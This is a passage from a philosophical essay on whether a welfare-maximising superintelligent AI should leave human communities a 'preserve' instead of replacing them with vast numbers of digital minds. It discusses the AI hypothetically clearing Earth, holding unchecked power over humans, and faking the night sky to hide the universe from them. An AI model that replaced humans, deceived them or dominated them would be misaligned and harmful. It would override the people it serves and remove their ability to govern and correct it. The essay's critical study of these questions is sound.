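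The third community wants to create new minds. Bostrom's figures imply about 40 watts per digital mind, so a one-gigawatt power station could run 25 million of them. If their makers were careless or cruel, one building could contain more misery than most countries. Leaving might be easier for these minds than for Meliha, since they could travel over a cable if somebody at the other end would run them. But a maker could design a mind that never wanted to leave, and by Kukathas's test that mind would be as free as Fatima.

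If somebody has written a mind's preferences, its contentment is weak evidence that nobody has wronged it. Baccarini and Perhat describe a judge, Meghan, who convicts somebody on her best judgement after an intelligence agency has hidden evidence from her. They say that she has acted on the agency's conscience and not her own. Somebody who writes a mind's preferences has even more control over it than the agency had over Meghan. These minds need protection before they exist, and that probably means inspecting every large computer in the preserve. The farmers would hardly notice the inspections, but the community that wanted to build minds would find them very intrusive.

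If the new minds were happy, the AI would approve of them, but human neighbours would object because they would have less sunlight and perhaps a smaller share of the vote. The makers could move their project outside the region. Baum and Owe's plan normally keeps Earth life near Earth, but they accept that this might not apply if Earth life helped to optimise everything beyond it.

### Suffering and missing happiness

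The preserve lowers total welfare because some people and animals inside it suffer, and because everyone there is less happy than the minds the AI could have built from the same resources. Suppose that a tenth of the ten billion lives on Earth each century were as bad as a happy life is good. Compared with a century in which everybody was happy, the loss would equal two billion happy lives. Sparing Earth forgoes 5 × 10¹⁵ digital lives a century, which is about 2.5 million times as many.

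An aggregate-welfare AI regards these as two losses of the same kind and counts the suffering as much the smaller. Most people would see them differently. A child with untreated pneumonia exists and has grounds for complaint, whereas no existing person misses the happiness that the AI could have produced in the valley. The remedies also differ, since the child needs antibiotics, while the AI could recover the missing happiness only by taking the valley.

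So an agreement could let the AI prevent severe suffering in the preserve but forbid it to pursue extra happiness there. A general licence to reduce suffering could let the AI interfere with ordinary discomforts, such as farmers having to get up before dawn, so a short list of specific harms would be safer. Barry's list of things that people everywhere recognise as bad includes physical pain, loss of liberty, and lack of food and water. It would still need a threshold for pain, to exclude minor discomfort.

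Digital minds could change this comparison. If somebody used all of Earth's sunlight to run miserable digital minds, the suffering inside the preserve would be about as large as the happiness given up by setting the preserve aside. This is a good reason to regulate the creation of minds more strictly than anything the farmers do.

### Room for more people

Ten billion people growing in number by 1 per cent a year would become 10²¹ people after *t* years, where

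1.01<sup>*t*</sup> = 10¹¹, so *t* = ln(10¹¹) / ln(1.01) ≈ 2,545.

At ten billion people per star, they would need a hundred billion stars, or 40 per cent of the Milky Way. They could not reach them all in time, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across.

A larger preserve would delay the problem only a little. The table shows how long a population of ten billion could keep growing before each person had only 100 watts, roughly the power a human body uses. It assumes that every star is as bright as the Sun, that people turn all the light into food without waste, and that travel takes no time.

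| Region | People it could feed | Years to fill at 1 per cent a year | Years to fill at 0.1 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth and its sunlight | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| The Solar System | 4 × 10²⁴ | 3,400 | 34,000 |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 6,000 | 60,000 |
| The reachable universe | 4 × 10⁴⁶ | 8,500 | 84,000 |

Giving the preserve the whole galaxy instead of the Solar System would multiply its resources by 250 billion, but would add about 2,600 years of population growth at the faster rate. People outside the preserve would also have to stop multiplying eventually, though later than those inside. The volume of space that ships can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and steady percentage growth eventually overtakes any cube.

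If communities in the preserve do not limit their populations, their standard of living falls. With fixed resources and population growth of 1 per cent a year, each person's share halves every 70 years. Birth rates might settle at a sustainable level without any rule, but this would have to happen in every community. If a community of 400 farmers grew by 3 per cent a year while the others stayed level, it would number ten billion in under 600 years. A single cap for the whole preserve would let a fast-growing community crowd out its neighbours, so each community would probably need its own cap.

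A cap on the size of the community works better than a limit on births per couple, because people also leave. Suppose that every couple has the two children it is allowed, that all of them survive, and that a fifth of each generation moves away. After ten generations, the 400 farmers would be down to about 43. The birth limit and the right to leave would together nearly end the community, though neither would do so alone. Under a cap on size, couples could average two and a half children and so replace those who leave.

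The longer people live, the fewer births the population cap allows. A valley of 400 people who live for 80 years needs five births a year to keep its numbers steady. If they live for 800 years, it needs one every two years. The school would close, and most of the farmers' festivals would have hardly any children. A community that wants children around therefore has a practical reason to refuse longer lives, apart from any religious one.

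People could instead keep having large families and send the extra people outside. If births exceeded deaths by 1 per cent of the population each year, a preserve of ten billion would have to send out 100 million people a year to stay the same size. That number would stay constant, so the AI could easily accommodate the emigrants if they lived as software and stopped multiplying. If they kept having large families outside, the same problem would start again there.

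### Hiding the rest of the universe

*Stratified Utopia* proposes firewalls to stop people in the inner shells from learning about the outer ones, for several reasons. People who want an ordinary life do not want to feel that they are living in science fiction. They might find it hard to care about a hay harvest if they knew what was going on in other galaxies. Distant beings could also change these people's values by offering trades, presenting arguments, or just revealing that they exist.

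The last reason is serious, because a superintelligence might easily talk the valley's children out of their religion. But a complete firewall puts everybody in Meliha's position. They cannot choose to leave for places they have never heard of, so the first of Galston's conditions is not met.

Kukathas uses the story of Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the sirens without steering towards them. Baccarini and Perhat reply that only Odysseus acted on his own conscience. He covered his sailors' ears, though some of them might have thought the song worth dying for. The founders of a sealed valley would choose their own restrictions, as Odysseus did, but their children would live under restrictions that others had chosen for them, like the crew.

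Deception would also take some effort. If the preserve were only Earth, the AI would soon enclose nearby stars, and the farmers would see them go out unless it faked the night sky. A preserve the size of the Milky Way would need far less deception, because every individual star visible without a telescope is in our galaxy, and changes in the nearest other galaxies would take hundreds of thousands of years to become visible from Earth.

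A weaker firewall seems better to me. The farmers could know roughly what exists outside and teach it to their children, while the AI agreed not to advertise. The Amish know about television and mostly live without it. The philosopher Michael Otsuka proposed an archipelago in which even theocracies must prepare children to make an informed choice about leaving, but he admits that this could threaten some communities' survival. Perhaps a community has a weaker claim to survive if it can do so only when its children never hear of any other way of life.

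*Stratified Utopia* raises the concern that people behind a firewall would lead worse lives than those outside for the sake of things like tradition. As a remedy it proposes "uplifting", in which someone who dies in an inner shell wakes in a better one if she would endorse this on reflection. Somebody who believes that death should be final would stay dead. Alternatively, the AI could copy a living person, so that one copy stayed while the other moved outwards.

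Uplifting after death would greatly reduce the welfare lost by the preserve's inhabitants, since eighty hard years matter less if millions of good ones follow. It would not recover the happiness that other minds could have had from the same land. The AI would also have to guess what a dead farmer would have endorsed, because the firewall hid the offer from her while she was alive. Uplifting also weakens the case for treating sick children, because a child who died of pneumonia would go on to a better life. Her parents would still grieve, and the firewall would prevent anyone from telling them about that life.

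Copying does less to remedy injustice. If a woman's life in the valley is unjust, it remains unjust after she is copied, because she still lives there and gets nothing from her copy's happiness.

### Ideals that cannot share a universe

Some people would object to a preserve however well it worked. Thousand Nations' *the framework is libertarian but any community within it need not be* (2009) recounts Nozick's distinction between three kinds of utopian. Existential utopians want their kind of community to exist and are content to let others live differently. Missionary utopians want everybody to join but rely on persuasion. Imperialistic utopians would force everybody into one pattern. Only imperialistic utopians must reject a preserve, and an aggregate-welfare AI belongs with them because it ranks every other use of a star below its own.

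Humans can also want to impose their values on others. Baccarini and Perhat ask why, if conscience matters as much as Kukathas thinks, a group whose conscience requires it to stop others from sinning may not do so. If a believer thinks hedonium is blasphemy, keeping it far away doesn't help her. A division that leaves her the Solar System and fills 20 billion galaxies with hedonium might be the worst outcome she can imagine. Hiding it from her would spare her feelings, but she objects to its existing at all.

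One reader of *Stratified Utopia* worried about people who are appalled by wild nature. The author replied that such people usually care about suffering everywhere, so they would give up Earth in return for influence over distant galaxies. This is plausible for someone who wants to minimise total suffering, but it fails for someone who would find the universe unacceptable if there were any suffering on Earth at all. The author admitted having no good answer for that person but thought the view was rare. The reader was not reassured, and expected human values to diverge much further once people had unlimited power.

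Even a few people with such views could cause trouble if they had weapons, so the preserve would need a power strong enough to restrain them. Followers of a religion that commands conquest could still pray and hold festivals there, but they could not wage war. The preserve would therefore favour ways of life whose followers are content to live alongside others.

### Would it still be the same way of life?

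By now the farmers have accepted several limits. They must let a doctor treat their children, tell the children about the outside world, keep the village to 400 people and let anybody leave. They still farm by hand, pray before dawn and keep their day of rest.

Whether a way of life survives an imposed rule depends partly on what the people living it think matters. A cap on population would make no difference to an order of celibate monks, but it would violate a central belief of a faith that treats every child as a blessing no one may refuse. The Amish live under many American laws they did not choose, and few people would say they have stopped being Amish. More people would say so if a law required them to drive cars, even though that law might seem no more drastic than a speed limit.

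Guaranteed safety would change the farmers' way of life more subtly. They pray for rain because a dry summer could leave them hungry. If the agreement includes a minimum standard for food, the AI will feed them whatever happens, and their refusal to use a tractor becomes more like a hobby. They could ask the AI not to help, but then some of their children might starve, which the minimum standard is meant to prevent. Any guarantee strong enough to protect the children removes some of the danger that gave the farmers a reason to pray. Most farmers in history would still have accepted the guarantee at once, and many would have kept praying.

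The opposite mistake would be to preserve the valley too exactly. Parekh's schoolgirls drew on their tradition both to preserve and to change it, which is how traditions usually survive. If the farmers' great-grandchildren decide to buy a tractor, an AI that stopped them to keep the valley authentic would be treating them as exhibits. If they decide to join the digital minds instead, their way of life will have ended by absorption, which the rules of the preserve are meant to allow.

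## Reasons for keeping human ways of life that do not rest on total welfare

Few of the farmers would give total welfare as the reason an AI should leave their valley alone. They might say that the land is theirs, that they love it, or that nobody else should decide what happens to it. Philosophers have defended versions of all these answers. An AI could respect most of these versions while giving up very little, but two would require it to give up a large part of the universe.

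### Dying out and being gone

Human extinction could be bad both because people would suffer and die early in the process and because there would be no more humans afterwards. Some philosophers think only the process matters, so nothing bad would have happened if everybody freely stopped having children and the last people died old and comfortable. Others count the absence of humans as a further loss. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, saw nothing wrong with celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime imaginable. A few philosophers think the absence of humans would be an improvement, often because life contains so much suffering, but nearly all of them oppose killing anybody to bring it about.

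If only the process matters, it is hard to object to Shiller's plan for people to voluntarily have fewer children and make way for artificial successors. But the last generation might be unhappy. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many people would lose interest in much of what they do if they knew that nobody would come after them. A farmer, for example, might see no point in planting walnut trees unless the artificial successors would want the walnuts.

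An empty universe would have no happiness, no science and nobody able to act for moral reasons. Digital successors could supply all of these, but not the farmers' own hymns, jokes and weddings. So anyone who objects to a painless, voluntary replacement by happier minds must think that losing particular human practices matters in itself.

### Rights

Nozick thought that rights limit what we may do to a person, however much good would result. He argued that when someone is sacrificed for the overall good, that person loses the only life he has and other people gain. There is no larger social being that suffers the loss and then enjoys the benefit. On this view, the AI may not kill the farmers or seize their land, no matter how many happy minds it could create by doing so. Those minds have no competing right to exist, because until the AI creates them, there is nobody for the farmers to wrong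 by staying where they are.

Utilitarians find this puzzling. If killing an innocent person is terrible, five killings are presumably worse, so why may we not kill one person to prevent five other killings? Nozick answered that rights forbid each of us to treat people in certain ways, rather than being something to produce as much of as possible. The difference would matter in designing an AI. A machine that tried to minimise the number of rights violations might clear the valley to prevent a war elsewhere, whereas one that never violated rights itself would leave the farmers alone.

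Rights are also harder to defend when very large numbers of lives are at stake. Many people who believe in rights think they may be violated to prevent a catastrophe, and Nozick left that question open. If we may kill one innocent person to save a million, a utilitarian can ask why the AI may not clear Earth for the sake of half a million digital lives per human. A good answer is that the million people will die if we do nothing, while nobody dies if the AI never creates the digital minds. But this answer fails if the digital minds already exist and need the farmers' electricity to survive.

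Hendrycks tries to derive something like a right from a formula for weighing outcomes, but only the first version of the formula gives absolute protection. In an appendix, he first replaces the wellbeing *w* of an irreplaceable person with its natural logarithm, ln(*w*). If death counts as a wellbeing of zero, the logarithm falls towards minus infinity, so no finite gain to other people can make up for it. Negative numbers have no real logarithm, so to cover lives with more suffering than happiness, he uses ln(*w* + 1) when wellbeing is positive and a different curve when it is negative. The death of someone with a wellbeing of 9 then lowers the score by ln(10), or about 2.3, before any weighting for closeness, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh that.

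A small preserve could satisfy most claims based on rights. The farmers have a claim to their lives, their land and the sunlight they have always used, but not to other galaxies. John Locke thought that anyone who takes something unowned should leave "enough and as good" for others. Nozick read this condition as requiring only that other people not end up worse off, and the AI could meet it while taking nearly every star, because the farmers were not using them. Rights also protect people better than they protect practices. If the farmers' children all choose to leave, the farming ends without violating anyone's rights.

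### Loyalty to human beings

In "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams defended giving human beings special consideration because they are human. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, explains and defends the argument. Williams thought that human beings matter more to us and that this was enough to justify the special consideration. He did not claim that they are important from the universe's point of view, because he thought the universe has none.

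Critics call this preference for humans speciesism and compare it to racism. They would base moral status on sentience, rationality or the ability to act morally. Williams asked why these properties should count and humanity should not. If they count because we care about them, then humanity should count too, because we also care about human beings. If they are "simply better", the critic is again assuming that some things rank above others regardless of what anyone cares about.

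Williams also pointed out that racists who try to justify themselves usually claim that another race is less intelligent or has some other defect, and these claims turn out to be excuses. People who favour humans rarely offer excuses, because they already treat "it's a human being" as a reason. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replies that this difference is an accident, since a racist could also treat race as a reason that needs no support. Williams conceded that favouring humans could still be a prejudice despite the difference.

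Williams then imagined aliens, wiser and better than we are, who conclude that they would improve the universe by removing us, or by painlessly removing our prejudices and some of our cultural peculiarities. He thought that people who based moral status on rationality or sentience might end up collaborating with them. In his view, the only question left would be "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011), and humans could resist out of loyalty to their species, much as a people might defend its culture against a stronger group that wanted to absorb it.

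Speaking of Research argues that truly moral visitors from a more advanced civilisation would leave us alone. Science-fiction writers have thought of a rule against interfering with less advanced civilisations, so wiser beings should be able to as well. But an AI that maximises total welfare would follow such a rule only if doing so raised the total.

The utilitarian Peter Singer answered Williams in 2009. He thought the right and courageous choice would be to reject the tribal instinct and join whichever side was right. He added that it was far-fetched to suppose that a fair judge would find no other way to avoid much greater injustice and misery. The AI in this report has less justification than Singer's judge, since it clears the valley to add happiness, not to prevent misery. But Singer does not seem to rely on that difference. In a later interview, the economist Tyler Cowen described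 aliens who might just be happier on Earth than we are, and said he knew no utilitarian who would fight on their side. Singer replied that he would.

Savulescu thinks that humans could resist out of self-interest, even if morality favoured the other side. Grau objects that this does not answer Williams, who asked whether resistance could be morally justified. Williams also argued that an impartial observer who felt all the world's suffering would want to destroy the planet. Singer and Savulescu reply that such an observer would feel all the happiness too. Grau thinks that a sane person might find the suffering unbearable anyway. That may be true of a person, but a machine could add up suffering and happiness without feeling either.

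Williams's argument is strongest when humans are making the decision. It gives the engineers who might build an aggregate-welfare AI a reason not to, and everyone else a reason to stop them. But it gives the AI no reason to spare humans, because the AI is not human. A digital mind could even use the argument to defend its loyalty to other digital minds.

It is also unclear who counts as human. Savulescu imagines discovering that half the population is made of silicon. He says we would probably not mind, so species membership cannot be what matters to us. Grau replies that this shows only that the biological idea of a species does not matter, because we would still regard our silicon neighbours as human in the everyday sense. If Grau is right, the farmers' descendants might still be human after moving onto computers, and loyalty to humanity would not require anyone to keep a body.

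People can be loyal to humanity without wanting humans to claim other stars, so one planet might satisfy them. But a planet covered in cities would satisfy this loyalty just as well as one with farms. The farmers would also have to appeal to their loyalty to the valley, and Williams's comparison with a people defending its culture suggests that they could appeal to it in the same way as loyalty to humanity.

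We can also oppose replacement without giving humans a special rank. Baum and Owe, who reject speciesism, point out that someone who shares their view could still be troubled by the replacement of everything now alive.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar defends a similar partiality in *Humanity's End* (2010), which argues against enhancing people so radically that they stop being human. He thinks some experiences are valuable for members of one species but not for members of another. A human might therefore lose by becoming posthuman, even if a posthuman life is excellent for a posthuman. For example, a mind that could predict every harvest might get nothing from a harvest festival, but that gives farmers no reason to value their festival less. Utilitarians can accept all this and still say that the posthuman has more welfare.

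People who want to stay human for Agar's reason need only a preserve where they can do so. In later work, Agar also argued that we should not create beings of higher moral status than ours, because it might then be permissible to sacrifice us for their benefit. A preserve would not meet this objection, since it would let such beings fill the rest of the universe.

### Giving more weight to those who are close

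Most people care more about their own children than about strangers, and few think this is a fault. AI Frontiers notes that Singer admires Paul Farmer, a physician who thought loving his daughter more than other people's children showed a lack of empathy. Hendrycks takes the ordinary view and tries to make it precise. In Eigenism, his theory of weighted concern, the weight an agent gives another being depends on how much of the agent's distinctive pattern that being carries, including shared memories, values and projects. The agent can be a person, an AI or a whole community.

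If the pieces of information in a pattern are independent, the weight on being *i* is

*c*(*i*) = (1/*H*) Σ *H*(*X*)/*n*(*X*).

Here *H* is the total information in the pattern, and the sum covers every piece *X* that the being shares with the pattern. *H*(*X*) is the information in *X*, and *n*(*X*) is the number of beings who carry it. If all 400 farmers know a hymn, each gets a four-hundredth of the credit for it, but if only one old woman remembers the third verse, she gets all the credit for that verse.

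The division of credit stops a large population from winning by numbers alone. Suppose *M* barely happy AIs join a community of *N* happy people and share only generic information with it, such as a common language. If this information makes up a fraction *q* of the community's pattern, the community's score changes by about

Δ*S* = *q* × *M*/(*N* + *M*) × (*w*<sub>AI</sub> − *w*<sub>human</sub>).

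The score falls because adding the AIs reduces the credit given to people who are happier than the AIs. The AIs' total contribution cannot exceed *q* × *w*<sub>AI</sub>, however many are added.

But super-beneficiaries are happier than we are, so adding them raises the score, and replacing us with them could raise it too. If the original community carried its whole pattern and everyone in it had wellbeing *w*<sub>human</sub>, it would score *w*<sub>human</sub>. If digital minds with wellbeing *w*<sub>AI</sub> took its place and carried only the generic part, a share *q* of the pattern, they would score *q* × *w*<sub>AI</sub>. With *q* at 1 per cent, replacement would raise the score if each digital mind were more than 100 times as happy as a human. Hong's digital minds were exactly 100 times as happy, so if they had learned enough from human books to carry 5 per cent of the pattern, replacing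 humanity with them would multiply the score by five.

Hendrycks imagines a mayor of Chicago who could sell the city's parks to buy a supercomputer that feels intense bliss. He thinks selling them would betray the city, because the machine has no connection to the people who live there. This argument works against hedonium, which has no connection to human life, but it is less reliable against minds that grew out of human culture, which may be the kind people are most likely to build.

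The blog post *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* argues that similarity to us is no reason to care more about someone. If it were, someone who shared my favourite colour would deserve slightly more of my concern, and I should save a stranger's child from a fire instead of my own if the stranger's child were more like me. The post also objects that Eigenism gives the wrong reason for helping a child, since we should do it for the child's sake and not because the child is partly us. These objections are convincing, but they do not count against the simpler view that parents have a special duty to their children.

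By the post's calculation, the rough weights in Hendrycks's appendix also imply that each of us matters about 360 billion times as much to ourselves as a foreign stranger does. Sparing Earth requires a preference of half a million to one, and applying even that among humans would mean letting half a million strangers die to save one neighbour. Partiality is more believable as a permission to refuse certain sacrifices than as an enormous multiplier on some people's welfare.

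Hendrycks hopes to make AIs protect people by giving them long, private histories with particular humans. An AI that had shared a person's life for decades would lose part of itself if that person died. The farmers refuse such AIs, so no AI would have a history with them, and they would have to hope that other people's AIs cared about them indirectly.

Eigenism would also require more than a reserved planet. Hendrycks wants people to withhold significant autonomy from AIs until society has absorbed them. If this took a century, about 300 galaxies would move out of reach, by Ord's estimate. He also suggests that future communities could use archives to restore the dead as simulations, which might need little energy. At 40 watts each, the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived would use about one part in 40,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

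### Keeping what already exists

In "Rescuing Conservatism", the political philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have a reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something more valuable. Someone who would destroy any painting to get a slightly better one cares about the amount of beauty in the world, but not about any of the paintings. Cohen thought utilitarians make this mistake about everything. He also described a more personal attachment, such as his own to an old pencil eraser that he would not have wanted to exchange for a better one.

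An outsider can value the farmers' way of life as the particular thing it is, while the farmers also value it because it is theirs. An AI cannot share Williams's loyalty, but it can value the farmers' way of life as an outsider does if its designers give it some concern for existing things.

Utilitarians may suspect that Cohen's principle is only a preference for whatever we are used to. Suppose that the valley already held 48,000 happy digital minds, and somebody proposed to delete them to make room for 400 farmers. Nearly everyone would object, and Cohen could too, because the digital minds would then be the existing valuable things. His principle is therefore consistent, but it does not favour humans as such. If the AI replaced us, the principle would then protect our replacements.

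The principle also has limited weight. Cohen did not think that we must always keep what exists, however much better the alternative. Baum and Owe likewise treat preservation as one finite value among others, and they mention that someone who loves nature for its richness might rather turn a desert into a forest than preserve the desert. If existing lives counted ten times as much as possible ones, the AI would still clear the valley to replace each farmer with 120 equally happy minds. The principle works better when the AI judges how fully it has satisfied each of its aims, because keeping one planet could then almost completely satisfy the aim of preservation.

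Cohen's view concerns only what already exists, so it gives nobody a claim to new resources. But it requires more than keeping the present farmers alive. If they lived comfortably in a hotel while machinery covered their fields, they would survive, but the way of life Cohen wanted to keep would be gone.

### Living by someone else's permission

The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that we are unfree whenever somebody else has unchecked power to interfere with us, even if he never uses it. A slave with a kind master may never be whipped, but that depends on his master staying kind. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, another of Pettit's examples, Torvald dotes on his wife Nora and lets her do almost anything, but she still needs his permission. Pettit calls such power domination, and thinks it wrong even when the person who holds it is generous.

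If the AI could take a preserve back whenever it liked, the humans in it would depend on its goodwill, as Nora depends on her husband's in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. AI Frontiers calls the 0.01 per cent share a "terrarium", although it amounts to two million galaxies. On Pettit's view the word would still be fair, because a larger preserve does not make its inhabitants less dependent.

A utilitarian will reply that unused power harms people only by making them anxious, and that the AI could calm them by being reliably kind. AI Frontiers reports that one utilitarian, Matthew Adelstein, wants to hand control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because he thinks they are more likely than humans to answer moral questions correctly. Pettit could accept that such AIs would govern better and still object that people would no longer govern themselves.

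Pettit's critics also reply that any large enough group of our neighbours could overpower us if it chose to, so on a strict reading nobody has ever been free. Pettit can answer that laws and elections restrain our neighbours, whereas nothing would restrain an all-powerful AI. The farmers may see this differently from both sides. They already believe that they live by God's permission and do not feel wronged by it, though they might not trust a machine in the same way.

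Human independence requires giving up a lot of potential welfare, because the AI's power has to be limited everywhere. Humans could try to match that power, but they might need about half the reachable universe to do so. They could instead keep control of the AI, as citizens control a government. They could then veto what it did in other galaxies, including filling those galaxies with happy minds.

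The AI might also give up the ability to invade. To do so, it would have to design every mind it built, in every galaxy, so that none could enter the Solar System by force. If this restriction lowered what each galaxy could achieve by one part in a billion, the total loss would equal what 20 galaxies could achieve, while sparing Earth loses only about a billion-trillionth of one galaxy. People would also need some way to check that the restriction was still working two billion light years away.

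The expansion of the universe will eventually separate groups of galaxies for good. If the AI and all its machines had left our group by then, nobody here would need its permission to live. But the separation will take roughly a hundred billion years, and the Sun will die long before that.

### Leaving the whole cosmos as it is

Some environmental philosophers think that stars and lifeless planets have value too. Baum and Owe describe the case for leaving the universe beyond Earth alone. Natural processes formed the universe, including life on Earth, and may be worth respecting even where nothing lives. It may also be arrogant to impose values that developed on one planet on all the others. The universe will keep changing as stars burn out and galaxies collide, but people and machines could refrain from rebuilding it.

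Baum and Owe argue that turning dead planets into Earths seems clearly good, because it is almost unthinkable that turning Earth into another dead planet would be good. This shows that a living planet is worth more than a dead one, but a dead planet could still have some value.

Strict utilitarians have to say that nature is worth nothing unless it affects somebody's welfare. According to the textbook chapter *Near-Utilitarian Alternatives*, they must accept that blowing up a planet would be permissible in a hypothetical case where it harmed nobody. They can add that anyone who wanted to do this would seem disturbingly callous and might do real harm in ordinary circumstances. Readers who find this inadequate can value nature in itself as well as welfare, but then they have to decide how many happy lives an untouched star is worth.

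A small share would be enough for people who only want good examples of untouched nature to be preserved. Baum and Owe mention proposals for "planetary parks", which would keep parts of other planets in their original state after humans settled there. The AI could likewise leave a thousand galaxies of different kinds alone, which would be only one galaxy in every 20 million.

However, a small share of the stars would not satisfy a preservationist who thinks every untouched star matters equally. Both sides then value resources linearly and want the same stars, so neither can gain a star without the other losing one. Leaving every star alone would forgo about 10⁴⁷ digital lives a century. It would also prevent humans from settling other planets, so even the Milky Way, which Bostrom wanted to keep for our descendants, would have to stay empty.
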